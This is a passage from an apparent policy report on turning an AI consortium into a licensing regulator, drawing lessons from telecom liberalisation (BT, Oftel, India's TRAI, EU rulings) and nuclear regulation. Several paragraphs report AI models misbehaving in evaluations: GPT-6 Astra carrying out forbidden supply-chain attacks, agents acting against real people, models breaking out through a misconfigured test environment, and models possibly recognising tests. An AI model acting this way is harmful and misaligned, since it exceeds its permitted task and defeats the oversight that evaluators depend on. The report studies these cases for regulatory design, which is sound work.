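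British Telecom (BT) showed how an operator could use such powers against competitors. It could make "schemes", legal rules that set its charges and conditions. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the schemes restricted London agencies that relayed telex messages between foreign countries for less than a direct connection would cost. The European Commission ruled in 1982 that these restrictions broke competition law. Italy challenged the ruling, arguing that BT had been making public rules, not acting as a business. The European Court of Justice rejected the challenge in 1985 because the schemes set the terms on which BT sold its services.

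### Britain from 1981 to 1991

Britain dismantled its telephone monopoly in stages. The British Telecommunications Act 1981 moved telephones from the Post Office to BT, a new state-owned corporation. BT had its own board and accounts, so outsiders could see its finances separately from the postal service's. The Act also let the government license competitors and began to take equipment approval away from BT. The British Standards Institution wrote technical standards, and a new approvals board assessed equipment against them.

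In 1982 the government licensed Mercury, a private company, to build a rival network. Nearly every telephone customer was still connected to BT, so Mercury's customers could reach them only if BT agreed to complete the calls. The two companies could not agree on terms, and Britain had no telecom regulator to settle them.

The Telecommunications Act 1984 abolished BT's monopoly, required BT to hold a licence like any other operator, and created a regulator, the Director General of Telecommunications, supported by an office called Oftel. The minister kept the power to issue licences, and the Director General enforced them. If a company objected to a change in its licence, the Director General had to refer the change to the competition authority. In October 1985 Oftel decided the terms on which BT had to carry calls for its competitor Mercury. The government sold just over half of BT in November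 1984 and most of the rest in 1991 and 1993.

Competition was still limited, because in 1983 the government had promised to license no other national fixed-line network for seven years. This protected Mercury while it built its network, but it also made BT more attractive to investors. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) cites a remark attributed to Michael Beesley, an economist who advised on the British reforms, that "privatization is the enemy of liberalization". A government selling a company will get more for it if buyers expect few competitors. *Telecommunications Privatization in Developing Countries* describes the same trade-off elsewhere, where a period of exclusivity may raise the sale price but delay better service.

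### India's contested separation

India licensed competitors and created a regulator while its telecom ministry was still running most of the network.

| Step | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|
| Operator gets its own corporate body | 1981 (BT) | 1986 for Delhi and Mumbai (MTNL), 2000 for most of the rest (BSNL) |
| First private network competitors get licences | 1982 | 1994 |
| Separate regulator | 1984 | 1997 |
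| Who issued licences after that | The minister, until individual licences ended in 2003 | The government, to the present |
| Sale of the operator | Majority in 1984 | BSNL remains state-owned |

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) soon clashed with the ministry. In 1997 it struck down an increase in the ministry's charges for calls to mobile phones. It then objected when the ministry moved to let MTNL, a state-controlled operator, into the mobile market without first asking for TRAI's recommendation. In 1998 the Delhi High Court sided with the government, so the government could continue to decide who competed with the largest operator, which it owned.

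In January 2000 the government replaced TRAI's members and moved dispute settlement to a new tribunal. The revised law required the ministry to ask for TRAI's advice on new licences, but the ministry could still reject it. Critics saw the changes as punishment for an assertive regulator. However, the tribunal gave companies a place to take disputes with the ministry. Later that year, the ministry's network operations became BSNL.

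India's experience shows the risk of letting the consortium's political council keep the power to license while a new safety agency only advises it. Even if the agency were independent of the laboratory, the council could still reject its advice on every important decision.

### The law on approving rivals' equipment

The clearest ruling on the dual role of operator and regulator came from a Belgian case. The Régie des Télégraphes et des Téléphones (RTT), a public body, ran the country's telephone network, sold telephones, and decided which other suppliers' telephones customers could connect. RTT took GB-Inno-BM, a retail chain, to court for selling telephones that RTT had not approved.

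In December 1991, in *RTT v GB-Inno-BM*, the European Court of Justice held that European competition law did not allow a state to let a network operator set the specifications for other companies' telephones, and check whether they met them, while it competed with those companies. RTT pointed out that nobody had shown that it treated a rival unfairly, but the court did not think this mattered, because the power to decide which telephones could connect gave RTT an obvious advantage over its competitors. The court accepted that somebody had to protect the network and its users, but said an independent body could do that.

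By then the European Commission had ordered states to end this combination of roles, in *Commission Directive 88/301/EEC* (1988). According to EU Monitor's *Directive 1988/301*, states had to withdraw exclusive rights to import, sell, connect and maintain telephone equipment, and had to publish the physical characteristics of the points where it connected to the network. From July 1989, a body independent of the companies selling equipment or services had to write specifications and approve equipment. France at first relied on separate directorates inside one ministry, and in 1993 the court held that these were not independent of each other.

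Directive 90/388 applied the same idea to services, though at first it let states keep their monopolies on ordinary voice calls. In its recitals, the European Union (1990) described how states restricted competition by stopping companies from connecting leased private lines to the public network through devices such as multiplexers, which combine several signals on one line, or by charging companies for access. From July 1991, the directive also required an independent body to issue the licences for these services.

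In *Procureur du Roi v Lagauche and others* (1993), a case about approving radio equipment, the European Court of Justice accepted that the rules on free movement of goods allowed a public body to approve equipment it had not supplied if applicants could challenge its decisions in court. But a right of appeal would not have made RTT's role lawful under competition law, because RTT competed with the applicants. The EU's courts later applied similar reasoning to sports bodies that both authorise and organise competitions.

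An AI consortium that kept its laboratory and sold models in Europe would be in much the same position as RTT. It might claim immunity as an international organisation, but the European states that gave it power over its rivals could still face a legal challenge. The ruling is also useful as an argument because it doesn't require an applicant to prove bias.

### International and current European rules

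In 1996 negotiators at the World Trade Organization (WTO) produced a Reference Paper with common rules for telecom regulation. Section 5 requires the regulator to be "separate from, and not accountable to, any supplier of basic telecommunications services" and impartial towards everyone in the market (WTO, *Negotiating Group on Basic Telecommunications*, 1996). Section 4 requires governments to publish their licensing criteria and the time a decision normally takes, and to give a refused applicant reasons on request. According to the International Telecommunication Union, about 63 of the 69 governments that made commitments under the WTO telecom agreement accepted the paper in whole or in part.

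When governments agreed to this, the main supplier in almost every country was a state-owned monopoly, as Digital Regulation Platform's *Regulatory independence* explains. Even so, Edwards and Waverman note that neither the Reference Paper nor the EU rules of the time explicitly required governments to separate all regulatory work from politics. A regulator could be independent of the telephone company but still take orders from a minister whose government owned the company. *Regulatory Challenges and Opportunities*, an American guide for other governments, lists several forms that regulators have taken, including a department inside a ministry and a separate body that answers to a ministry.

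The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, requires national regulators to be legally distinct from telecom companies and functionally independent of them. A state that owns or controls such a company must keep regulation structurally separate from its work as an owner. Regulators may not take instructions from anyone when they carry out their main tasks under the Code. Their heads serve for at least three years, and a government can dismiss them only on grounds already set out in national law. Regulators must also have their own budgets and enough staff.

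In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Code with a Digital Networks Act that would apply directly in every member state. The Code's rules on independence stay in force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt a replacement.

### Does it help to create the regulator first?

*An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten, 1999) covers 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. It compares each country with itself over time (fixed effects), so that permanent differences such as geography don't distort the result. Privatising the telephone company was associated with fewer telephone lines per person and less capacity to connect new ones. Where a country combined privatisation with an independent regulator, connection capacity rose. Competition from mobile operators that the old monopoly did not own had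 the clearest benefits, with more lines, more payphones and cheaper local calls.

*Does sequencing matter* (Wallsten 2002) studied 197 countries between 1985 and 1999. Countries that had a separate regulator before privatisation had more telecom investment and more fixed and mobile telephones per person than countries without one. Investors also paid more for the telephone companies in those countries, which fits the idea that buyers demand a discount when they don't know what rules they will face. The published version, *Of Carts and Horses* (Wallsten 2003), reports the same pattern for investment, telephones per person and sale prices.

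It is hard to know how much of this the regulators caused. The 2002 study counted regulators as independent if they said they were, which Edwards and Waverman call "clearly problematic". Wallsten himself thought having a separate regulator was better evidence of a country's willingness to reform than of what the regulator achieved. A government that prepares carefully for a sale probably does other things well too, and fixed effects cannot remove differences that change over time.

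Causation might also run in the other direction. If a government creates a regulator because its network is already attracting investors, the investment that follows will make the regulator look more effective than it is. Gasmi and Recuero Virto's *The determinants and impact of telecommunications reforms in developing countries* analysed 86 countries from 1985 to 1999 and tried to explain both the reforms and their effects.

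Creating the regulator first can also have drawbacks. *Do reforms sequences matter for telecom sector performance* (Cambini, Ezzat and Staropoli, 2017) compared 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa from 1995 to 2010. Having a regulator before privatisation improved access to telephones, but fixed-line prices rose. The higher prices may partly reflect the end of political subsidies, so they don't necessarily mean that the regulator failed.

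Cambini and colleagues also cite Germany as a country that opened its market and privatised before it created an independent regulator. The regulator began work in 1998, after the first sale of shares in Deutsche Telekom. In 1998, Deutsche Telekom charged competitors 1.00 eurocents a minute to complete a local call, well below the EU average of 1.45. A country with capable ministries and courts may still do reasonably well even if it gets the order wrong. An AI consortium would have less institutional support, because there would be no international ministry ready to regulate its licensees.

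### State ownership and the price of access

Edwards and Waverman measured the conflict of interest. A new telephone company has to pay the old monopoly an interconnection charge to complete calls to the monopoly's customers. The charge is income for the monopoly and a cost for its competitor, and the regulator can set it or change what the companies negotiate. Edwards and Waverman gathered data on these charges for the 15 countries then in the EU from 1997 to 2003, a total of 101 observations with a few gaps.

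Each regulator received a score based on 12 formal features, each worth up to one point. Several concerned appointments, such as whether members had fixed terms and whether the legislature helped choose them. Others covered the regulator's funding, staff, experience and powers, and whether it shared its job with a ministry. Scores ranged from 1.5 for Austria in 1998 to 10.25 for Italy in 2003.

Competitors paid more when the government owned more of the telephone company, unless the regulator had enough formal independence. The table shows the extra charge, in eurocents a minute, under full state ownership compared with full private ownership and an equally independent regulator. The first and last rows extend the same equations to other independence scores.

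| Regulator's independence score | Simple regression | Preferred estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| 5.5 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 6.5 (about average) | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 7.5 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The extra 0.38 cents a minute at an average score was large compared with the sample's average charge of 1.07 cents. A company sending 100 million minutes of calls to the monopoly's network would pay about €380,000 more. One further protection for the regulator would remove almost all of this extra charge under the preferred estimate, but it would take more than two under the simple regression. Where the state owned no shares, the regulator's independence made little or no difference to the charge.

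Costs don't seem to explain the pattern. Telephone networks are cheaper to run where people live close together, but charges in 2003 were hardly related to population density. Between 1998 and 2003 the average charge fell from 1.45 to 0.71 cents, faster than any obvious change in costs would explain.

In their preferred estimate, Edwards and Waverman tried to account for factors that might have affected both the regulator's independence and the charges, such as a country's general attitude to competition. They replaced each regulator's independence score with a prediction based on whether it fell in the bottom, middle or top third of the sample. This helps less than it might seem, because the ranking comes from the same scores. If pro-competition countries tended to have both independent regulators and low charges, they would also tend to rank highly.

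The study's 101 observations are also not fully independent, since many rules and charges stayed the same from one year to the next. When Edwards and Waverman used only data from 1997 and 2003, they had 28 observations and found effects of similar size, though with less statistical confidence. The main result also held when they dropped each of the 12 features in turn. However, too little changed within each country to estimate many of the effects from changes over time, so the findings about ownership depend heavily on comparisons between countries. An earlier study by Bauer, which used only 15 observations from 2000, also found higher charges under state ownership but no benefit from regulatory independence.

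The estimates are a poor guide to any one country. Luxembourg's government owned all of its telephone company in 2003, and its regulator scored 5.5. The preferred estimate implies that state ownership added 0.73 cents to a charge of only 0.82 cents. A private company would then have charged about 0.09 cents, but no country in the sample had a charge below 0.44 cents. The estimated effect is an average over several years in which charges were often much higher.

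Formal rules are also an incomplete measure of a regulator's independence. Britain's regulator scored only 5.75, yet Britain had the EU's lowest charge in 1998 and 2003, and most industry experts considered its telecom regulation the EU's benchmark for independence. Edwards and Waverman suspect that countries with weaker traditions of independence adopt stronger written rules to reassure investors. A new AI regulator would have no such tradition, which is a good reason to give it more written protection than Britain gave Oftel.

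### When the state keeps its shares

Many governments gave the job of regulating telephone companies to bodies legally separate from them, but kept stakes in the companies. In 2003 the state still owned all of Luxembourg's operator, 59% of France's, half of Belgium's and 43% of Germany's. These governments wrote telecom law and often appointed the regulators, and they still gained when the operators did well.

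Selling only some of the shares may not help much in the short run, because a government that plans to sell the rest next year has a strong reason to keep the share price up, and so to go slowly on competition. Selling everything removes that financial motive, but governments can still want to protect a national company or please voters with low prices. Edwards and Waverman cite American research which found that political institutions, such as whether regulators were elected or appointed, affected the prices that competitors paid even when telephone companies were fully private.

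The same problem could arise if an AGI developer became a regulator. Suppose the members of Forethought's proposed project turned its business into a company and divided the shares in the same proportions as before. The United States would own 52% of a leading developer while helping to govern the body that licensed the developer's competitors. Even if the consortium closed its own laboratory, the members would have to sell their shares to remove this conflict, or at least keep the officials who managed those shares away from licensing.

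### What telecom suggests for an AI consortium

Telecom reform took the power to regulate away from operators such as BT and Belgium's RTT and gave it to separate bodies such as Oftel. The operators kept the networks and most of the engineers. Converting an AGI developer into a regulator would instead keep the power and the engineers together in the old organisation. Telecom reform is therefore better evidence for a new regulator than for a converted one. It is also evidence that a new regulator can take on a powerful former monopolist, as Oftel did in BT's dispute with Mercury about a year after Oftel opened.

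If the members followed a sequence like the one Wallsten's results support, they would first put the laboratory in a separate legal body with its own accounts. They would then move safety standards and model approvals elsewhere, and staff the regulator before it issued its first outside licence. They would sell or close the laboratory last. Waiting is risky because companies that have spent billions under one set of rules will fight hard against stricter ones. However, Wallsten measured investment and telephones per person, so his results can't show that this order would make AI safer.

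Equipment approval is the closest parallel to licensing a model. Under telephone regulation, one body eventually wrote the standard, a laboratory tested a sample telephone against it, and an authority dealt with products that failed. An AI regulator could divide the work the same way, even if the consortium's former researchers wrote most of the first standards. A laboratory can test a telephone's voltage in an afternoon and expect every copy to behave alike. AI models are less predictable, and a model can become much more dangerous when someone gives it new tools. The approving body would therefore need far more discretion than a telephone regulator had, which makes its independence more important.

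If newcomers at first had to license the consortium's models, the licence price could decide whether they survived, much as BT's interconnection charges could for Mercury. The study of European charges suggests that governments with a stake in the consortium's revenue would tolerate high prices, so a body without such a stake should set or at least review them. That body could require the consortium to charge its own laboratory the same price as everyone else.

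Telecom companies also knew much more about their own costs than anyone else did, and regulators responded in part by comparing companies. The EU published benchmarks based on its three lowest interconnection charges, which made it harder for an expensive operator to claim that its costs were unavoidable. An AI regulator could compare safety reports in a similar way. If four licensees reported deceptive behaviour in about 2% of test runs and a fifth reported none, inspectors would know to examine the fifth first, since it might have a worse test rather than a safer model.

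Comparison can also mislead. Ireland's regulator once used average prices from other countries to set interim charges for parts of the Irish network, when data on Ireland's own population density would have given a significantly different answer. If all five AI developers relied on the same faulty test, their reports would agree and the regulator would not find the fault by comparing them. The regulator might also have fewer than five developers to compare in the first years after a monopoly.

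### Where telecom is a poor guide

Telecom regulators mainly controlled prices and access, and usually counted new competitors as a success. An AI safety regulator will sometimes have to keep a competent company out of the market. Studies that measure telephone lines and call charges can show whether separation made a regulator fairer to newcomers, but not whether it made the regulator better at spotting a dangerous product.

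Telecom mistakes were also easier to correct. If Oftel set a charge too high, it could lower it later, and BT could disconnect a faulty telephone. In 2012 India's Supreme Court cancelled 122 mobile licences that the ministry had improperly issued in 2008. The companies lost a great deal of money, but their customers could move to other networks. A court could cancel an AI developer's licence just as easily, but by then the developer might already have published the model's weights.

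## Keeping technical expertise without building frontier models

Telecom reform left most of the engineers with the operators, so the new regulators had to find their own. A consortium that closed its laboratory and became a regulator would start with better-informed staff than any regulator has had, but their knowledge would immediately begin to go out of date.

### What the consortium knows on the day of conversion

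The consortium's researchers would know how to train frontier models, including which data to use and which settings make a run fail. This would help them spot implausible claims in a licence application, as long as licensees trained their models in a similar way. A new design could make much of this knowledge irrelevant within a year or two. The consortium might not hear about smaller improvements, because licensees would treat them as trade secrets.

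Records of past failures should stay useful for longer. After the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, the UK's AI Security Institute simulated such situations to see whether a new OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, would also attack targets outside its task (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The institute knew what to look for from the earlier incidents, but it said nobody yet has a reliable way to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

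Evaluation tools can go out of date before anyone uses them. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest hacking test so far. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved the test the first time the institute used it. A consortium's tests would probably have the same problem, although the software for running tests and recording results would last longer than the tests.

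Tacit skill is hard to preserve because people can't fully write it down. An experienced researcher may look at a graph of a training run and sense that something is wrong well before she can explain why. She takes that skill with her if she leaves, and it probably fades if she stays but only reads other people's reports.

### How quickly a reviewer falls behind

In an open letter to business leaders about cyberattacks, the UK government cited the institute's assessment that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before. Researchers usually track progress with time horizons like the one METR tried to measure for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months.

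If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^3, or 8, during a 12-month review. For a reviewer who left the laboratory 18 months ago, it has grown by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23. If models could complete ten-hour tasks when she left, they can now complete tasks that would take a person about 226 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work.

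Other estimates of the doubling time vary widely. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months and adds that two later models substantially exceeded that trend. For a mixed set of tasks, METR (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It had calculated 109 days for the same period with an older set of tasks, so the choice of tasks matters a good deal. METR's original 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The research firm Lyptus applied METR's method to hacking tasks and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

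| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 71 times |
| UK government's letter | 4 months | 8 times | 23 times |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 14 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 8.9 times |
| METR, since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times | 3.6 times |

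A model that can complete tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous, and a reviewer who is behind by that factor hasn't become less useful in the same proportion. But even on the slowest estimate in the table, models at the end of a year-long review could complete tasks more than twice as long as those at the start.

The estimates in the table all come from years in which companies competed freely, so the pace after a monopoly could be quite different. A cautious consortium might have slowed progress, and staggered licences could keep it slow. Alternatively, newcomers might catch up quickly by using chips they already owned and hiring people who knew the consortium's methods. Progress might then be faster than any of the estimates for a year or two. The consortium would therefore need ways to update its knowledge that did not depend on a particular forecast.

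### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but doesn't train its own. According to its website, it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the best-funded agency of its kind and puts its American counterpart's budget at $10 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Testing is much cheaper than building, at least at this scale. The institute's annual budget before that pledge was roughly a tenth of the $1 billion that chips for a year-long training run of 10^27 FLOP would have cost at 2025 prices.

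The institute had tested more than 30 models by spring 2026 and had access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). These agreements are voluntary and generally let the institute test models before release, sometimes without the safeguards in the public versions.

AISI used such access to test models on Zero Energy, a simulated network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it finished, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and one important Windows protection was switched off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which gave the models an easier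 start than it intended. The result is good evidence that the newer models are much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but weaker evidence of how they would perform against a well-defended company.

### Access and the regulator's own computers

Guaranteed access to licensees' models would cost the regulator little, because the licensees would already have paid for the training. If the licence required it, access could begin as soon as a model existed. The regulator would still depend on licensees to hand over the right model, and on their governments to allow it.

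The institute has had trouble with both. Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official describing this as the policy for every new frontier model.

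In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When a country relies on someone else's technology, he added, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A licensing treaty should therefore bind governments as well as companies, by forbidding member states from blocking or delaying the regulator's access.

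A regulator without access to closed models could still test models whose weights are public. On the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, though the gap has since narrowed. If capabilities double every four months, a lag of 6 to 10 months means the best closed models are 2.8 to 5.7 times as capable.

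The regulator's own computers would let it test models without the licensee watching. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 1,000 H100 chips would cost about $31 million, before buildings and electricity. Installing them could take many months unless member states shared existing supercomputers, as Britain does. Running a test often costs much less. For example, twelve attempts at Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. But the institute has warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do and that the most informative tests may be expensive (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

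Having its own computers would make the regulator dependent on chip suppliers and give thieves one more place to steal a model's weights. Tests can also go wrong. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that most testing could resume by 1 October. A licensing regulator that paused its riskiest tests would have to delay decisions or make them without those results.

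### Contracted laboratories and the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), doesn't build reactors. Its research office decides what to study, and its contractors include the Department of Energy's Idaho, Oak Ridge and Sandia national laboratories. The 1974 law that created the NRC requires other federal agencies to provide research services when the NRC asks, and the NRC pays for the work.

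The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can check what companies tell it. If a company submits a calculation showing that a reactor's fuel will stay cool after a pipe breaks, the NRC can simulate the same accident with a computer program that it controls. It can also pay for experiments to test the program, as it did in Idaho in the late 1970s. An AI regulator could similarly ask an outside laboratory to repeat a licensee's safety tests, while the regulator's own staff design the tests and interpret the results.

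The arrangement has made the NRC dependent on laboratories that belong to the department that promotes nuclear power. Idaho, for example, also helps to develop new reactors. An AI regulator would have a similar problem if its contractors also worked for the companies they evaluated. Contractors can also make dangerous mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems because a misconfigured test environment at an outside company was still connected to the internet.

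Nuclear research also moves slowly. Planning for Idaho's large test reactor began in the early 1960s, but its first pipe-break test with a nuclear core didn't take place until 1978. The delay was a problem for the nuclear regulator, but the results still applied to reactors that would run for decades. AI models change much faster, so an AI regulator would need standing contracts with laboratories that already had the staff and computers to begin a new test within days. It would have to pay for some of that capacity even when it had nothing urgent to test.

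### Secondments, grants and AI assistants

On a secondment, one of the regulator's researchers would work for a licensee for perhaps a year and then return. The regulator would pay her salary and do without her that year. She would learn more about current training methods than she could from any report, but she might lose some of her impartiality, as an embedded evaluator can. The regulator could keep her away from that licensee's applications for six months after she returned. If capabilities were doubling every four months, they would grow by a factor of 2.8 during that wait, leaving her knowledge out of date. A longer wait would better protect her impartiality but waste more of what she had learned.

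Research grants mainly help in the long run. The institute has over £15 million for grants, and in February 2026 it announced funding for 60 alignment projects. A grant may take years to produce a usable test, but it trains people whom the regulator could later hire. Academics may still need companies to give them models to study, though the regulator could reduce this dependence by letting grant-holders use its own computers. Some academics will also hope to work for those companies.

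AI systems can help with evaluations. In the supply-chain tests, the institute used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, including the results of the tested model's actions. This is quick and cheap, and the simulating models can improve along with the models they test. But the tested model may have recognised the simulation, which the institute considers the main limitation of its results. The regulator would also need a supplier for its AI assistants. Under Britain's 2026 budget, a new biosecurity programme will receive up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. A regulator that accepted such an offer could end up using one company's product to judge that company's next model. Using a competitor's model would help only if the two models didn't share blind spots.

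### Pay and recruitment

Once the consortium became a regulator, every new licensee would want to hire the people who built its models. If it started with 200 researchers and a fifth of those remaining left each year, only 102 would be there after three years. The best would probably get the most offers. Their moves would bring knowledge of the safety standards to the licensees, but could leave the regulator unable to judge whether those standards were met.

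Higher pay might be affordable. Suppose licensees offer $1.5 million a year and the regulator pays $300,000. Closing half the gap for the regulator's 60 most important reviewers would cost $36 million a year. If ten licensees split this equally, each would pay $3.6 million, or about 0.4% of the cost of chips for a $1 billion training run. The political difficulty is greater, because governments may refuse to pay officials several times what a prime minister earns. Bonuses paid only to researchers who stay for three or four years might be easier to defend.

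If the regulator kept MAGIC's non-compete clauses after conversion, it would stop newcomers from hiring some of the people most likely to build safely. A one-year paid break before joining a licensee would be a reasonable compromise. At a four-month doubling time, the frontier would advance eightfold during that year, so what a former reviewer remembered from rivals' applications would be less useful. The regulator would have to announce the rule before hiring, since some applicants would turn down a job that limited where they could work next.

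The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can attract people from frontier companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Part of the attraction is influence. The institute's August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, mentions "direct lines" to the prime minister's office and calls the institute the best place to shape AI development and government action. An international regulator could offer similar influence, perhaps along with the power to decide which models companies may build. But the institute can recruit from companies that keep training new people in frontier methods. Once the consortium's own staff had left, the regulator would also depend on its licensees to train future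 reviewers.

### Do testers need to have built models?

Critics of this approach argue that people who have never built a frontier model will miss failures that a builder would notice. For example, a builder may know that a small change in the training data can make a model seem safer in tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The institute's experience gives the critics some support, because the institute badly underestimated how soon a model would solve Zero Energy, and its staff did not prevent their own agents from acting against real people.

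However, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar mistakes in their own tests, despite their experience of building models. Outside testers have found important problems too. A member of the House of Lords, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, said that Anthropic released two models even though the institute had already found ways around their safeguards. If that is right, a licensing regulator with the same findings could have blocked their release.

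This evidence doesn't settle whether people can test frontier models well without experience building them, because some of the institute's leaders come from frontier laboratories and the companies give it technical help. The problems it publishes also exclude any it missed, which may never become known.

Regulators with experience building a technology may still misjudge which risks to study. In the 1970s, much of the NRC's safety research was about large pipes suddenly breaking, the danger at the centre of the emergency-cooling dispute. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open, and the operators made it worse because they misread what was happening. Engineers with plenty of experience designing reactors had helped set the NRC's research priorities, so more building experience might not have changed them.

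Before closing its laboratory, the consortium could test whether its model builders are better than outside testers at finding faults. It could secretly put faults into ten models, mix them with ten sound ones, and give both groups the same access and time to find the faults. If the builders found eight and the testers five, the difference could easily be luck, so the consortium would need to repeat the test with more models. After the conversion, it should also repeat the test every year with new kinds of model to see whether the former builders were losing any advantage they had.

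## Whether the regulator should keep building frontier models

If tests showed that the consortium's model builders find faults that other testers miss, the consortium would have a reason to keep them building. It would have at least three options between closing the laboratory and running it as a business.

| Option | What the regulator trains | Who may use it | How near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
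| Stop building | Nothing | Nobody | It has only licensees' models to study |
| Build test models | Small models or copies of older designs, some with deliberate faults | Its own testers and contractors | One to three years behind |
| Build for research | Full-size frontier models | Vetted researchers on sealed premises | At the frontier |
| Keep a reserve | The most capable system it can build | Emergency staff, after member states agree | At or ahead of the frontier |
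| Build and sell | Frontier models | Paying customers | At the frontier |

The research and reserve options may involve the same kind of model, but a research laboratory can delete its model when the experiments end, while a reserve system has to stay up to date and ready to run.

### The case for building, from 1946

The most developed argument for having a regulator build the technology it regulates comes from early plans to control atomic energy. In January 1946, a committee led by the American diplomat Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a proposal. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of the ideas. They wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

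Lilienthal's group first tried to design a workable inspection system. Countries would promise not to build bombs but would run their own reactors and enrichment plants, and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The group unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail, partly because of who the inspectors would be.

Lilienthal's group doubted that able people would want to be inspectors. Looking for evidence of bad faith would give inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task", and one estimate put the number needed for a single enrichment plant at 300. The group thought that pure policing would attract the sort of men who had enforced Prohibition, whereas the airlines had attracted talented young people because aviation was new and growing.

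They also doubted that inspectors would recognise evasion. Inspectors cannot search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of, and a country that meant to cheat would keep any such principle secret. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used a great deal of power, but no law of nature required this. If someone found a more compact method, an agency that only inspected might be the last to learn of it.

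Lilienthal's group proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and research atomic explosives. Countries and companies could operate safer reactors under licence. An applicant would submit a design, which the Authority's engineers would review and perhaps improve. The Authority would then lease the applicant "denatured" fuel, which nobody could use in a bomb without difficult processing. The group estimated that a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such power reactor into a few weapons.

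The Authority's engineers would visit licensed reactors mainly to give technical help, and would inspect them during those visits. Lilienthal's group expected this to work far better than formal inspection, because the engineers would know more than the people they were inspecting and could help them.

The Authority's monopoly would also make violations obvious, because anyone else's uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each mine was for.

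A converted consortium would lose this last advantage. Its licensees could lawfully train frontier models, so a large training run would no longer be a warning sign by itself. Lilienthal's group wanted to license only the safer work and keep the dangerous work exclusive. Their plan is therefore a better argument for a joint laboratory like the one in the Framework Convention than for a regulator that builds frontier models alongside its licensees.

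The Acheson-Lilienthal report's arguments that development work helps a regulator recruit good staff and recognise evasion still apply. The recruitment argument was a prediction, though, and now looks too strong, since the UK's AI Security Institute has hired senior people from frontier companies without building frontier models. The argument about evasion may be stronger for AI than it was for atomic energy. Lilienthal's group was confident that uranium would remain essential to atomic energy, and admitted that control would be vastly harder if someone could get that energy from clay. Controlling compute is less dependable because better algorithms keep reducing the amount a developer needs, so an AI regulator would have to notice such changes sooner than an atomic one.

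### The Baruch Plan and why nobody tested it

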